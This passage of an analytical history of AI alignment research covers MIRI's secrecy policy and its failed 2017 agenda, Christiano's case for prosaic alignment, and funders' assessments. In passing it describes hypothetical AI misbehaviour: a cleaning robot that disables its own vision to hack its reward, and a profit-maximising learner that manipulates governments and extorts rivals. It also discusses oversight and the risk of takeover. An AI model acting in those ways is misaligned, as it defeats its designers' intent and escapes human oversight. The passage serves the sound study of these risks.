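MIRI kept a larger share of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected, so the shortfall in these scores may reflect slow progress, secrecy or both. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It also stopped making such predictions because it could no longer forecast what it would disclose. Outsiders lost one of the few ways MIRI had given them to judge its research.

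### The case for privacy and the objections

Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. The policy applied to most of MIRI's research, not just the new directions. Soares wrote that the findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, and that waiting would let MIRI choose what to share and with whom. He didn't claim that the existing results were dangerous, and thought they had little practical use. He said he was explaining how he saw the decision, not offering an argument that should convince everyone.

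Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and harder to raise money from donors who couldn't see its work. It would get less feedback from outsiders and give them less help, and keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment through its workshops and other programmes, and Soares wasn't very worried about giving other researchers less help. He thought MIRI would probably face the full effect of the other drawbacks.

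Soares argued first that MIRI needed to move quickly. He thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was improving. Writing papers that outsiders could follow took time away from research. He thought most of the work inspired by concern about advanced AI was already outreach and field-building, so MIRI could do more good by working directly on the problem. He also believed that deconfusion is largely serial, because people can't resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. If so, a small group might do nearly as well as a large one, and its ideas could spread quickly once they made sense. He cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which let a 14-year-old skip years of muddled argument about AI risk.

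Readers discussed the policy on the forum LessWrong, under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post that linked to Soares's text. Ben Pace thought the policy was a very bad way to build a field, but made sense for an institute that cared only about its own research progress over the next few years. A reader called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on agents with limited effects on the world, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Soares had admitted that this was a real drawback for the few outsiders working on the same problems, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job. But the most exciting projects were open only to people who could work in Berkeley. If time was short, that was also a reason to avoid having two people solve the same problem.

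Soares also argued that half-formed ideas don't help outsiders much. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work, and he doubted that more rough notes would help them. Most scientists, he said, could ignore Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations. That is true, but the example also works against him, because Maxwell produced the equations by reading Faraday. Withholding rough notes works only if MIRI already employs the people who could develop them, or can recognise and hire them.

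In a related objection on LessWrong, Donald Hobson said that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers and were learning the subject from whatever MIRI published. If they joined MIRI five years later, they would already have spent years thinking along useful lines. He thought MIRI didn't need to write polished papers for them, because dedicated students would read rough scraps. I think this is the best of the early objections because it concerns the people agent foundations later failed to attract.

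MIRI's best-known reason for keeping its research private is that publishing it might speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able whatever their goals. Soares compared two kinds of mathematical insight. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 comes out as something between 2 and 3. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't make any calculation faster. If insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though nobody can sort pictures of cats with it alone. An insight of that kind might help people build powerful AI sooner without necessarily helping them align it.

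Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured long delays before release. This fits uneasily with his argument from haste. He acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to producing advanced AI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to affect capabilities much, and secrecy would matter less. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if there was very little. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the case for secrecy was weakest if little time was left, which was the situation that worried MIRI most.

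Later criticism came from inside the institute. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) is a dialogue about a project Kwa worked on from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The project came after the 2017 directions, but the worry about capabilities was much the same. The team feared that discussing their work with other alignment researchers would spread Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its progress. Kwa came to believe they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. He suggested that a team could work in public until it started getting impressive results, and only then go private.

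In the comments on the dialogue, Kwa very roughly estimated a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was useful, he put the chance that it would spread at 15% with a careful team, and at 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 2% to 8%. He had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risk about 7% to 23%. Even a small risk could outweigh the benefits of a project that was unlikely to succeed, so these figures don't show that the caution was foolish. Soares replied that he thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, which is very different from being confident that any particular idea would work.

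Soares's remaining argument was that researchers think more freely in private. Some at MIRI had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. They reported that their discussions ranged further at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues before worrying about publication. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how much he had gained from three years of working alone. The argument is plausible, but MIRI's evidence was its own researchers' impressions, with no comparison of what they produced.

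Privacy can also create barriers between colleagues. Kwa's team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project. Because the team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, they would have had to work out which of their insights came from which of his before sharing anything. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also withheld most of his detailed models from the team because he considered them too close to capabilities insights. He later said he had meant the team to rely on one member, Vivek Hebbar, to judge what to keep private, and that this message had perhaps not reached everyone. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months there than in any other part of his life.

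Secrecy also delayed criticism. When Kwa's team finally discussed their work with Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Outsiders also offered criticism, on a smaller scale, in the 2018 discussion on LessWrong. John Maxwell, a reader, noticed that MIRI used "optimisation" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that using one word for both was confusing MIRI. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, doubted that any replacement for neural networks could recognise cats without being very complicated. MIRI might have had good answers to both,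 but outsiders couldn't check them against the technical work.

### The failure of the 2017 directions

At the end of 2019, MIRI said it had made steady progress on the new directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He and some of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

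MIRI gave up on the project partly because Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard alignment was likely to be. In 2018 he had predicted that the nondisclosure policy would make MIRI's research significantly faster overall. It may have done so, but any gain was too small to keep the project going.

Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the new directions and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. MIRI remained distant from the rest of the field. Its research leaders were still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next projects to look unlike anything popular elsewhere.

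MIRI's announcement of the failure gave no technical account of what the researchers had built or where it had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore couldn't help decide between Soares's three explanations, and anyone who later looked for an alternative to gradient descent had little to learn from. In 2018, MIRI had seemed close to releasing one result, Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which he had found while working on the new directions. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI still described it as forthcoming in its review of that year.

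The work on embedded agency is much better documented in public. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose list of possible worlds may not include the true one. Both address problems that Demski and Garrabrant had described in *Embedded Agency*. But MIRI said that most of the work in its other research programmes was private, and that what it published was unrepresentative of the whole.

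Not all of MIRI's staff regarded the bet as a mistake. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee called the agent foundations team a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They also said a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear from those dates whether they meant the programme begun in 2017 or a later attempt.

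### Whether secrecy reduced the share of agent foundations

Secrecy could have kept people out of agent foundations by giving them less to read and fewer chances to work with MIRI. It could also have hidden results that would have attracted them, or left employers and donors unable to tell whether the research was any good. Some evidence supports each of these effects, but they can explain only a small part of the fall in the field's share of alignment research.

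MIRI's privacy policy probably explains little of the fall in agent foundations' share of the field. In McAleese's 2022 model of the field, MIRI's share had already fallen to perhaps 15% by 2016, two years before the policy. The field has also grown so much since then that even if a more open MIRI had tripled the number of people in agent foundations organisations in 2025, their share would have been only about 4%.

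A tripling would still have mattered a great deal to the subject, and there were people to recruit. In 2018, a few months before MIRI announced the policy, more than 170 people applied for 30 places on its summer programme, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before, even though the 2018 programme was more mathematical. Without comparable figures for later years, it is impossible to say whether interest fell afterwards. But the 2018 applicants outnumbered everyone who worked in agent foundations organisations at any time in the following seven years, so even a modest loss of interest among such people could have changed the size of the subject.

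MIRI's own hiring doesn't show the effect that Soares feared. The institute nearly met its target of ten new researchers, and its team reached about 20 under the policy. Its spending roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, so donors didn't abandon it at once either. If secrecy did put people off, they were probably people who might have taken up the subject at a university or on their own and who depended on published work and conversation with MIRI's staff, but nobody seems to have counted them.

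Newcomers also had plenty to read about the older agenda. MIRI published *Embedded Agency* in the same season that it announced the policy, Garrabrant wrote a set of exercises to teach the basic mathematics, and the Alignment Forum had much more. But newcomers had no account of the work that MIRI's leaders considered most promising. A student could learn logical induction from public sources, but would also learn that the people who knew the subject best were now excited about other work, which they wouldn't describe.

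Agent foundations is less likely to have shrunk because MIRI kept successful research private. MIRI's 2017 research directions produced little that satisfied even the people working on them, so publishing the work would mostly have revealed its failure sooner. Knowing sooner might have helped agent foundations if MIRI had then moved its engineers and its leaders' attention back to embedded agency. It might equally have persuaded more people to leave, as Shlegeris's criticism would have persuaded Kwa.

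Outsiders had trouble judging MIRI's work long before 2018. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which the pseudonymous reviewer Larks wrote before the policy, describes the research as abstract, rarely of immediate use and therefore hard to assess independently. Larks also thought that few people outside MIRI would produce such work, even if they worried about the same risks. Secrecy made the problem worse, and it still bothered a prospective donor who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, after the institute had given up technical research. The commenter thought that large private donors might accept MIRI withholding most of its work, but that this was a poor way to ask the public for money. A MIRI employee replied that the institute didn't publish full lists of its projects because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because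 it feared speeding up AI.

MIRI's caution may have influenced people elsewhere too. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) complains that alignment researchers were becoming paralysed by the fear of speeding up AI. If this fear was common, it probably harmed agent foundations more than other areas, because MIRI had the most influence there. But the complaint is one writer's impression, and the number of published safety papers was rising steeply at the time.

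The clearest evidence that secrecy held people back comes from the training of new researchers. Kwa's team had little research experience, and the one person who could teach them MIRI's approach felt unable to tell them most of what he thought. In the discussion of Kwa's experience, another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. These limits mattered more because agent foundations had so few experienced researchers who could help.

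The failure of the 2017 research directions probably hurt agent foundations more than the secrecy did, and public research could have failed in the same way. For about three years, MIRI's leaders put their main effort, and much of their hiring, into a programme they then gave up. The research team had about 20 people in early 2020 and, by Larsen and Lifland's count, 11 in 2022.

Kwa's reasons for leaving also suggest that secrecy was not the main cause. He thought the team had been too cautious about sharing, but he went part-time in March 2023 because the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on. He wanted to do research where he could tell sooner whether he was making progress. He was most excited about interpretability and AI control, where he saw a lot of good new work.

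## Prosaic alignment and why it drew researchers

Interpretability and AI control, the subjects that attracted Kwa, belong to prosaic alignment, which is research that assumes people will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, without new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Most people who entered the alignment field after 2017 worked on some form of it.

Christiano set out the case for prosaic alignment in a November 2016 essay on what he called "prosaic AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can. It would be prosaic if people built it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Christiano thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward.

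### Christiano's argument

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, without claiming that it was likely, and thought this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depended on understanding how to think. If AGI did need new ideas, it would probably still use many of the same techniques, so work on aligning prosaic AGI would not be wasted.

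He also thought nobody knew how to align such a system. He imagined a company run by a reinforcement learner whose reward is profit. The company might make cheaper goods than any human firm, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept control of the learner's hardware and reward. Reinforcement learning could maximise a quantity that was easy to calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to carry out people's wishes. Researchers would not learn how by building the system, since by definition prosaic AGI brings no deep new insight.

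Christiano then argued that work could start at once. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might conceivably become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of tinkering, but nobody could write the corresponding code for alignment. Researchers lacked ideas, and they could look for them without knowing the details of future networks. Christiano also put a limit on how much those details could matter. Suppose the most likely of several possible designs has a one in four chance of being right. If a researcher bets on that design now, a quarter of the time her work will be as useful as if she had known the answer. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make her at most four times as productive on average.

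Timing strengthened the case for working on prosaic alignment. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. AI that arrived that soon was also more likely to be prosaic. As a rough illustration, suppose prosaic AGI has a 10% chance of arriving early and something else has a 90% chance of arriving late. An hour spent on the early case is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and an hour on the late case is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The factor of ten was only a guess, but it explains how someone could put most of the field's effort into a possibility he considered little more than 10% likely.

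Lastly, Christiano argued that trying to align prosaic AGI would be useful even if it failed. If prosaic AGI is impossible to align, nobody will be able to make it safe after building it, and the world will have to coordinate to avoid building it. Strong evidence that it is impossible to align would change what researchers worked on, and he thought AI developers would probably need to see such evidence before they seriously considered another approach.

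Christiano was answering two groups. One held that nobody could do useful work on alignment before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that if prosaic AGI was plausible, they might already know what it would look like, and if they still couldn't do useful work, that was a reason to worry. The other group, which included several people at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that the only good route was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that nobody should be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and MIRI's arguments were nowhere near that rigorous.

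### MIRI's reply

MIRI's leading researchers shared Christiano's basic fears about very capable systems, and both sides thought patching one failure would usually lead to another. They disagreed about whether anyone could trust a system without understanding how it thinks.

MIRI thought that people who don't resolve a confusion tend to hide it inside a system they don't understand. For example, suppose someone trains a neural network to guess which mathematical statements are true. The network has to deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but its builders have learned nothing about how. By contrast, a programmer who makes a chess computer search through moves and replies, as Shannon described, can explain why it chose a move, because she can imagine going through the same steps herself. MIRI's researchers wanted an explanation like this for a system that helps people, and without one they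 found it hard to see why anybody would believe the system was aligned.

Christiano suspected that no such explanation might exist. The details of good reasoning could be as messy as biology, and attempts to write down how people think had not produced the most capable AI systems. He also argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they were unlikely to invent a better way of building AI than everyone else put together. He thought they should instead look for a way to make an aligned version of whatever worked that was nearly as efficient. MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent went against this reasoning, and its failure is some evidence for Christiano's view, although only one small team worked on it, for about three years.

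He also had a rough plan, in which people would check a few of a fast machine's decisions very carefully because they can't check them all. If each decision takes the machine one second, and a person spends eight hours examining one in every million, the checking takes only about 3% as long as the machine's work. The person can also use AI systems that have already passed such checks, so each system helps supervise a more capable one.

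The weakest part of Christiano's case was probably his claim that failure would be informative. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was more pessimistic than either side, thought efficient aligned AI was almost certainly possible in principle, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build it. He thought it might take much more time and money than unaligned AI, for many untidy reasons. Christiano expected a clearer result, either a general method or a particular design with an argument for why nobody could align it. Ten years later researchers had neither, which is closer to what Dai predicted.

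### Problems that researchers could turn into experiments

Christiano's essay gave a reason to work on present methods, but it contained few problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. He had helped to supply such problems five months earlier, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* described five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents, meaning harm that its designers neither intended nor expected, and illustrated all five with an office-cleaning robot.

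| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. |
| Scalable oversight | Its owners can't check everything it does, and it throws away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers. |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. |
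| Robustness to distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh products that worked well on a factory floor. |

The first problem is hard because nobody can list everything the robot might break. A designer might instead penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would try to prevent all change, including changes that other people make. She could compare the world with how it would have turned out if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. She could also penalise the robot for having too much influence. But the standard mathematical measure of influence counts how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts off the power to a million homes gets the same score as any other yes-or-no choice.

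These difficulties are as philosophical as anything in MIRI's agenda. Deciding what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is close to Demski and Garrabrant's question about what it means to consider an action one will not take. Amodei and colleagues, however, also described an experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a simulated room full of vases. Nobody has told the agent to avoid the vases, and the layout changes every time. A researcher can try different penalties, count the broken vases and publish the results without settling what "doing nothing" means.

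"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed similar tests for other problems. To study distributional shift, a researcher could train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, then play it noisy or accented speech and measure whether it becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. To study oversight, the researcher could have an agent learn an Atari game while seeing its true reward only a few times, so that it would have to discover that the score on the screen is usually a good substitute for that reward. A harder version could let the agent tamper with the display.

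Researchers in both programmes cited the evolved circuit that turned itself into a radio. Soares and Fallenstein had used it to argue for theory, while Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. They thought these failures had general causes, which researchers could study by deliberately producing the failures. They mentioned MIRI's work on several of the same topics, but described it as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning.

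They also let a doctoral student work on safety without first persuading her supervisor that machines might take over the world. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Reviewers could judge the student's paper by their usual standards. Journals and conferences had no comparable place for deconfusion, as Soares complained two years later.

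Researchers may learn little about a strong system from an experiment on a weak one, and this was MIRI's main objection. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in places. For example, they suggested leaving a deliberate loophole in the reward and stopping any agent that used it, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere. In 2016 MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda, which covered eight research areas and set a stricter standard. A solution had to apply to systems much more capable than any that existed, so it could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact. The standard is sensible if the aim is to control superintelligent AI, but in 2016 no experiment could show that a method met it.

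### How new researchers entered the field

The most detailed history of the laboratory teams is *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo (2026), who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. His main criticism is that alignment researchers sped up AI, so his account of their motives is not neutral.

Around 2018, according to Ngo, researchers at the laboratories were discussing three similar proposals for supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which developed his plan for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike proposed training systems to help people evaluate the next system. But all three spent much of their time on engineering, such as training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Ngo thinks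 this work soon had little to do with the proposals' theoretical merits.

Language models also strengthened the argument that work could start now. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a passage that Ngo quotes from the company's first paper, its researchers wrote that earlier alignment work could be excused for being narrow or speculative because there was no general and highly capable AI to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Alignment researchers who wanted to run experiments in 2016 had to use simple simulations with objects such as vases. By 2021 they could study systems that held conversations, and the best places to do so were the companies that had these systems.

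Ngo suggests that money, prestige and closeness to power may also have drawn people to laboratory jobs. He says these motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, but he expects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige. The jobs were also open to people from outside machine learning. DeepMind's technical safety team had trouble recruiting because few AI researchers took AGI seriously, so around 2018 it mainly hired people without the traditional background. Some of them might otherwise have considered MIRI.

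Agent foundations, meanwhile, had a reputation for being open only to exceptional mathematicians. One researcher recalled mentoring three people who cared about alignment and could do good work on it, but he had to convince each of them that they didn't need very advanced mathematics. He also thought that MIRI's apparent contempt for experiments had repelled machine-learning researchers for years. These are one person's impressions, but they fit Soares's view that only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the older research.

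Training programmes offer better evidence, because they record what newcomers worked on. The best documented is MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 429 people applied that winter and 63 took part. The organisers ideally wanted people who had done postgraduate-level research and knew roughly what AI Safety Fundamentals' introductory alignment course teaches, but they encouraged others to apply too. Interpretability featured in 52% of the scholars' final presentations.

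MATS chose its mentors, who then chose the scholars. Rocket and colleagues worried that picking too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the make-up of the whole field, since a cohort of about 60 was large compared with a technical field of about 500. They decided that interpretability had become too dominant, and by the winter of 2025 MATS had reduced its share in favour of oversight, control and evaluations, which test what models can and will do. This corrected an imbalance within prosaic alignment but did little to change how much of the work was prosaic rather than theoretical.

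Selection also favoured programmers. In the winter of 2023–24, some applicants for experimental projects took a general coding test. According to Rocket and colleagues, 40% of the accepted scholars got a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test did not keep theorists out of theoretical projects, and Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, was a mentor that winter. But newcomers who could program well had many more mentors to choose from than those who could only prove theorems.

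MATS (2025) lists the posters its 98 scholars presented in the summer of 2025. Excluding the security track, the posters divide as follows.

| Research track | Posters |
|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 |
| Evaluations | 14 |
| Interpretability | 11 |
| Agency | 9 |
| Governance and strategy | 8 |

Most of the nine posters under "agency" were not on agent foundations. One, for example, was about how language models negotiate with weaker ones. At most four came close, including one on alternative decision theories for planning and one on a mathematical theory of agents that would apply at every scale. Ngo supervised the latter and one other. Even counting all four, agent foundations made up only 7% of the 55 technical posters in the table. This is more than its share of the field's workforce that year, so MATS does not seem to have been less welcoming to the subject than the rest of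 the field.

MATS has kept growing. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, its largest cohort up to then. For the winter of 2027, its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 mentors or teams under "empirical", seven of them also under biosecurity. It lists six under "theory", four of them also under "empirical". The two listed only under "theory" are Ngo and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

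These figures count the places on offer, so they don't measure how many newcomers would have preferred agent foundations. The 170 applications to MIRI's summer programme in 2018 suggest some demand. But a research area with many mentors trains many people, some of whom soon become mentors themselves. Eyon Jang, for example, was a MATS scholar in 2025, studying whether models can resist training by avoiding certain behaviour, and is a mentor for winter 2027. Agent foundations had few people who could teach it, and MIRI's secrecy limited what many of them could say.

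Alex Turner is one example of a researcher interested in theory who ended up supervising research on language models. In 2018, he was posting as TurnTrout, was frustrated by MIRI's secrecy, and was planning a dissertation on the side-effects problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By 2025 he was a mentor at MATS, and his scholars' three posters were all about the effects of training language models in particular ways.

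### The forecast and the strategy

Prosaic alignment combines a forecast about how people will build advanced AI with a strategy for making it safe. Ngo accepts the forecast, writing that AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also credits Christiano with predicting that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. But some of the strongest believers in scaling were wrong about dates. Leike argued at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, which was too soon, though closer to the truth than most of his colleagues' views.

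Ngo disputes the strategy. He thinks people took the success of Christiano's predictions as evidence for the research that Christiano and his colleagues were doing at OpenAI. But someone can be right that neural networks will lead to AGI and wrong about how to make those networks safe. This point holds even though Ngo has a stake in it, since he says he is now excited about agent foundations and supervises work on it.

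Christiano contrasted aligning prosaic AI with understanding intelligence deeply enough to build a different kind of AI. Ngo thinks this left out a third option, in which people build AI from neural networks without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of agents to align it. He thinks Christiano missed this option because he treated building and aligning AI as separate steps, when in practice developers apply alignment techniques throughout training. The name "prosaic alignment" added to the problem because many readers took it to mean that the alignment methods had to be prosaic too, whereas Christiano apparently meant the alignment of prosaic AI by any method.

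This is a good criticism of how people came to use the term, but it is less fair to Christiano. His argument that neural networks deserve attention applies just as well to someone who studies them with a theory of agents. By 2017 people on both sides were discussing ways to combine the two programmes. Christiano himself favoured an agent foundations approach to the problem of how an agent could learn rules of reasoning that hold up on questions where nobody can give it quick feedback. One suggestion was for theorists to find an ideal method, even if it was too slow to run, and then use Christiano's techniques to train a neural network to imitate it. But hardly anyone tried to combine the programmes, and a newcomer who wanted to would have needed to learn both subjects.

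Other researchers think that events have supported the strategy as well as the forecast. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. This counts against the fear that researchers could not make useful progress on systems they didn't understand. But the essay also argues that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that models remain vulnerable to people who try to make them misbehave.

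The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team defended a step-by-step version of the strategy in a discussion with Ngo. On this view, developers need to get safely from each generation of AI to the next, which requires, among other things, that no generation takes over. They don't yet need a method that will work for superintelligence. Ngo replied that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so developers could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He also thought that much of the good news so far was luck, and that "safe" means something different for a chatbot than for a system that could overpower its makers. Their disagreement resembles the one between Christiano and MIRI in 2016, except that the prosaic side now has ten years of results, all from systems that could not have taken over.

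Some researchers who work on current systems share part of Ngo's worry. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined people from Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, to found a non-profit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that they did so because they believed "alignment is not on track". They plan to pursue several neglected lines of research, hoping to find techniques that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

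## How funders judged agent foundations

Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to alignment research. Its staff and advisers studied agent foundations closely before deciding how much of it to fund, and they doubted that it would help. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $14.6 million in four grants between 2016 and 2020, but it spent much more on other approaches.

### The 2016 grant

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the first grant to August 2016. (Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funders, make their grants through Good Ventures.) MIRI received $500,000 for one year, when it was spending about $2 million a year. The staff had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

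Open Philanthropy chose the smaller amount after an unusually thorough review. MIRI sent it five recent results that MIRI thought were particularly good, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself. One of the five, logical induction, existed only as a presentation, which Dewey and Christiano assessed. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) read each of the other four. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

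Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reference by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers' discussion suggested that the work as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

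Before the review, MIRI predicted that readers with so little time would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were only weak evidence of slow progress. Open Philanthropy knew about the prediction but saw no better way to answer the question. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

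The staff also thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. They worried too that only one of MIRI's researchers had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money anyway, partly because it might have misjudged the research and few other funders would support the work. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, and expected MIRI to bring more people and a wider range of views into a tiny field. Part of the grant was a thank-you for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy warned that in two or three years it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

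### Dewey's assessment of highly reliable agent design

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design, which he defined as the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying way. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, but the results neither captured MIRI's views very well nor persuaded them. He fell back on a simpler argument:

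1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, so they should start by working one out.

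Dewey agreed with much of this. Like MIRI, he thought AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, for most or all of the same reasons. He accepted that there might be a point after which nobody could intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

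Dewey's main doubt was whether such a theory would apply to real systems, and he put the chance that it would at perhaps 25%. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but the most he had heard was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. A complete theory might also take too much computing power to use, or describe a system in the wrong terms. For example, someone might prove that a neural network predicting its next input approximates an ideal reasoner, but learn nothing about how the network could fail. Much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017.

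Dewey also thought that if the work were good basic science, it would have attracted more support from AI researchers. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, which could explain some of their indifference. But the reviewers of 2016 had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, which suggests they weren't simply prejudiced. Researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility. Dewey gave most weight to his technical advisers, who understood why alignment mattered and were strong researchers by ordinary standards.

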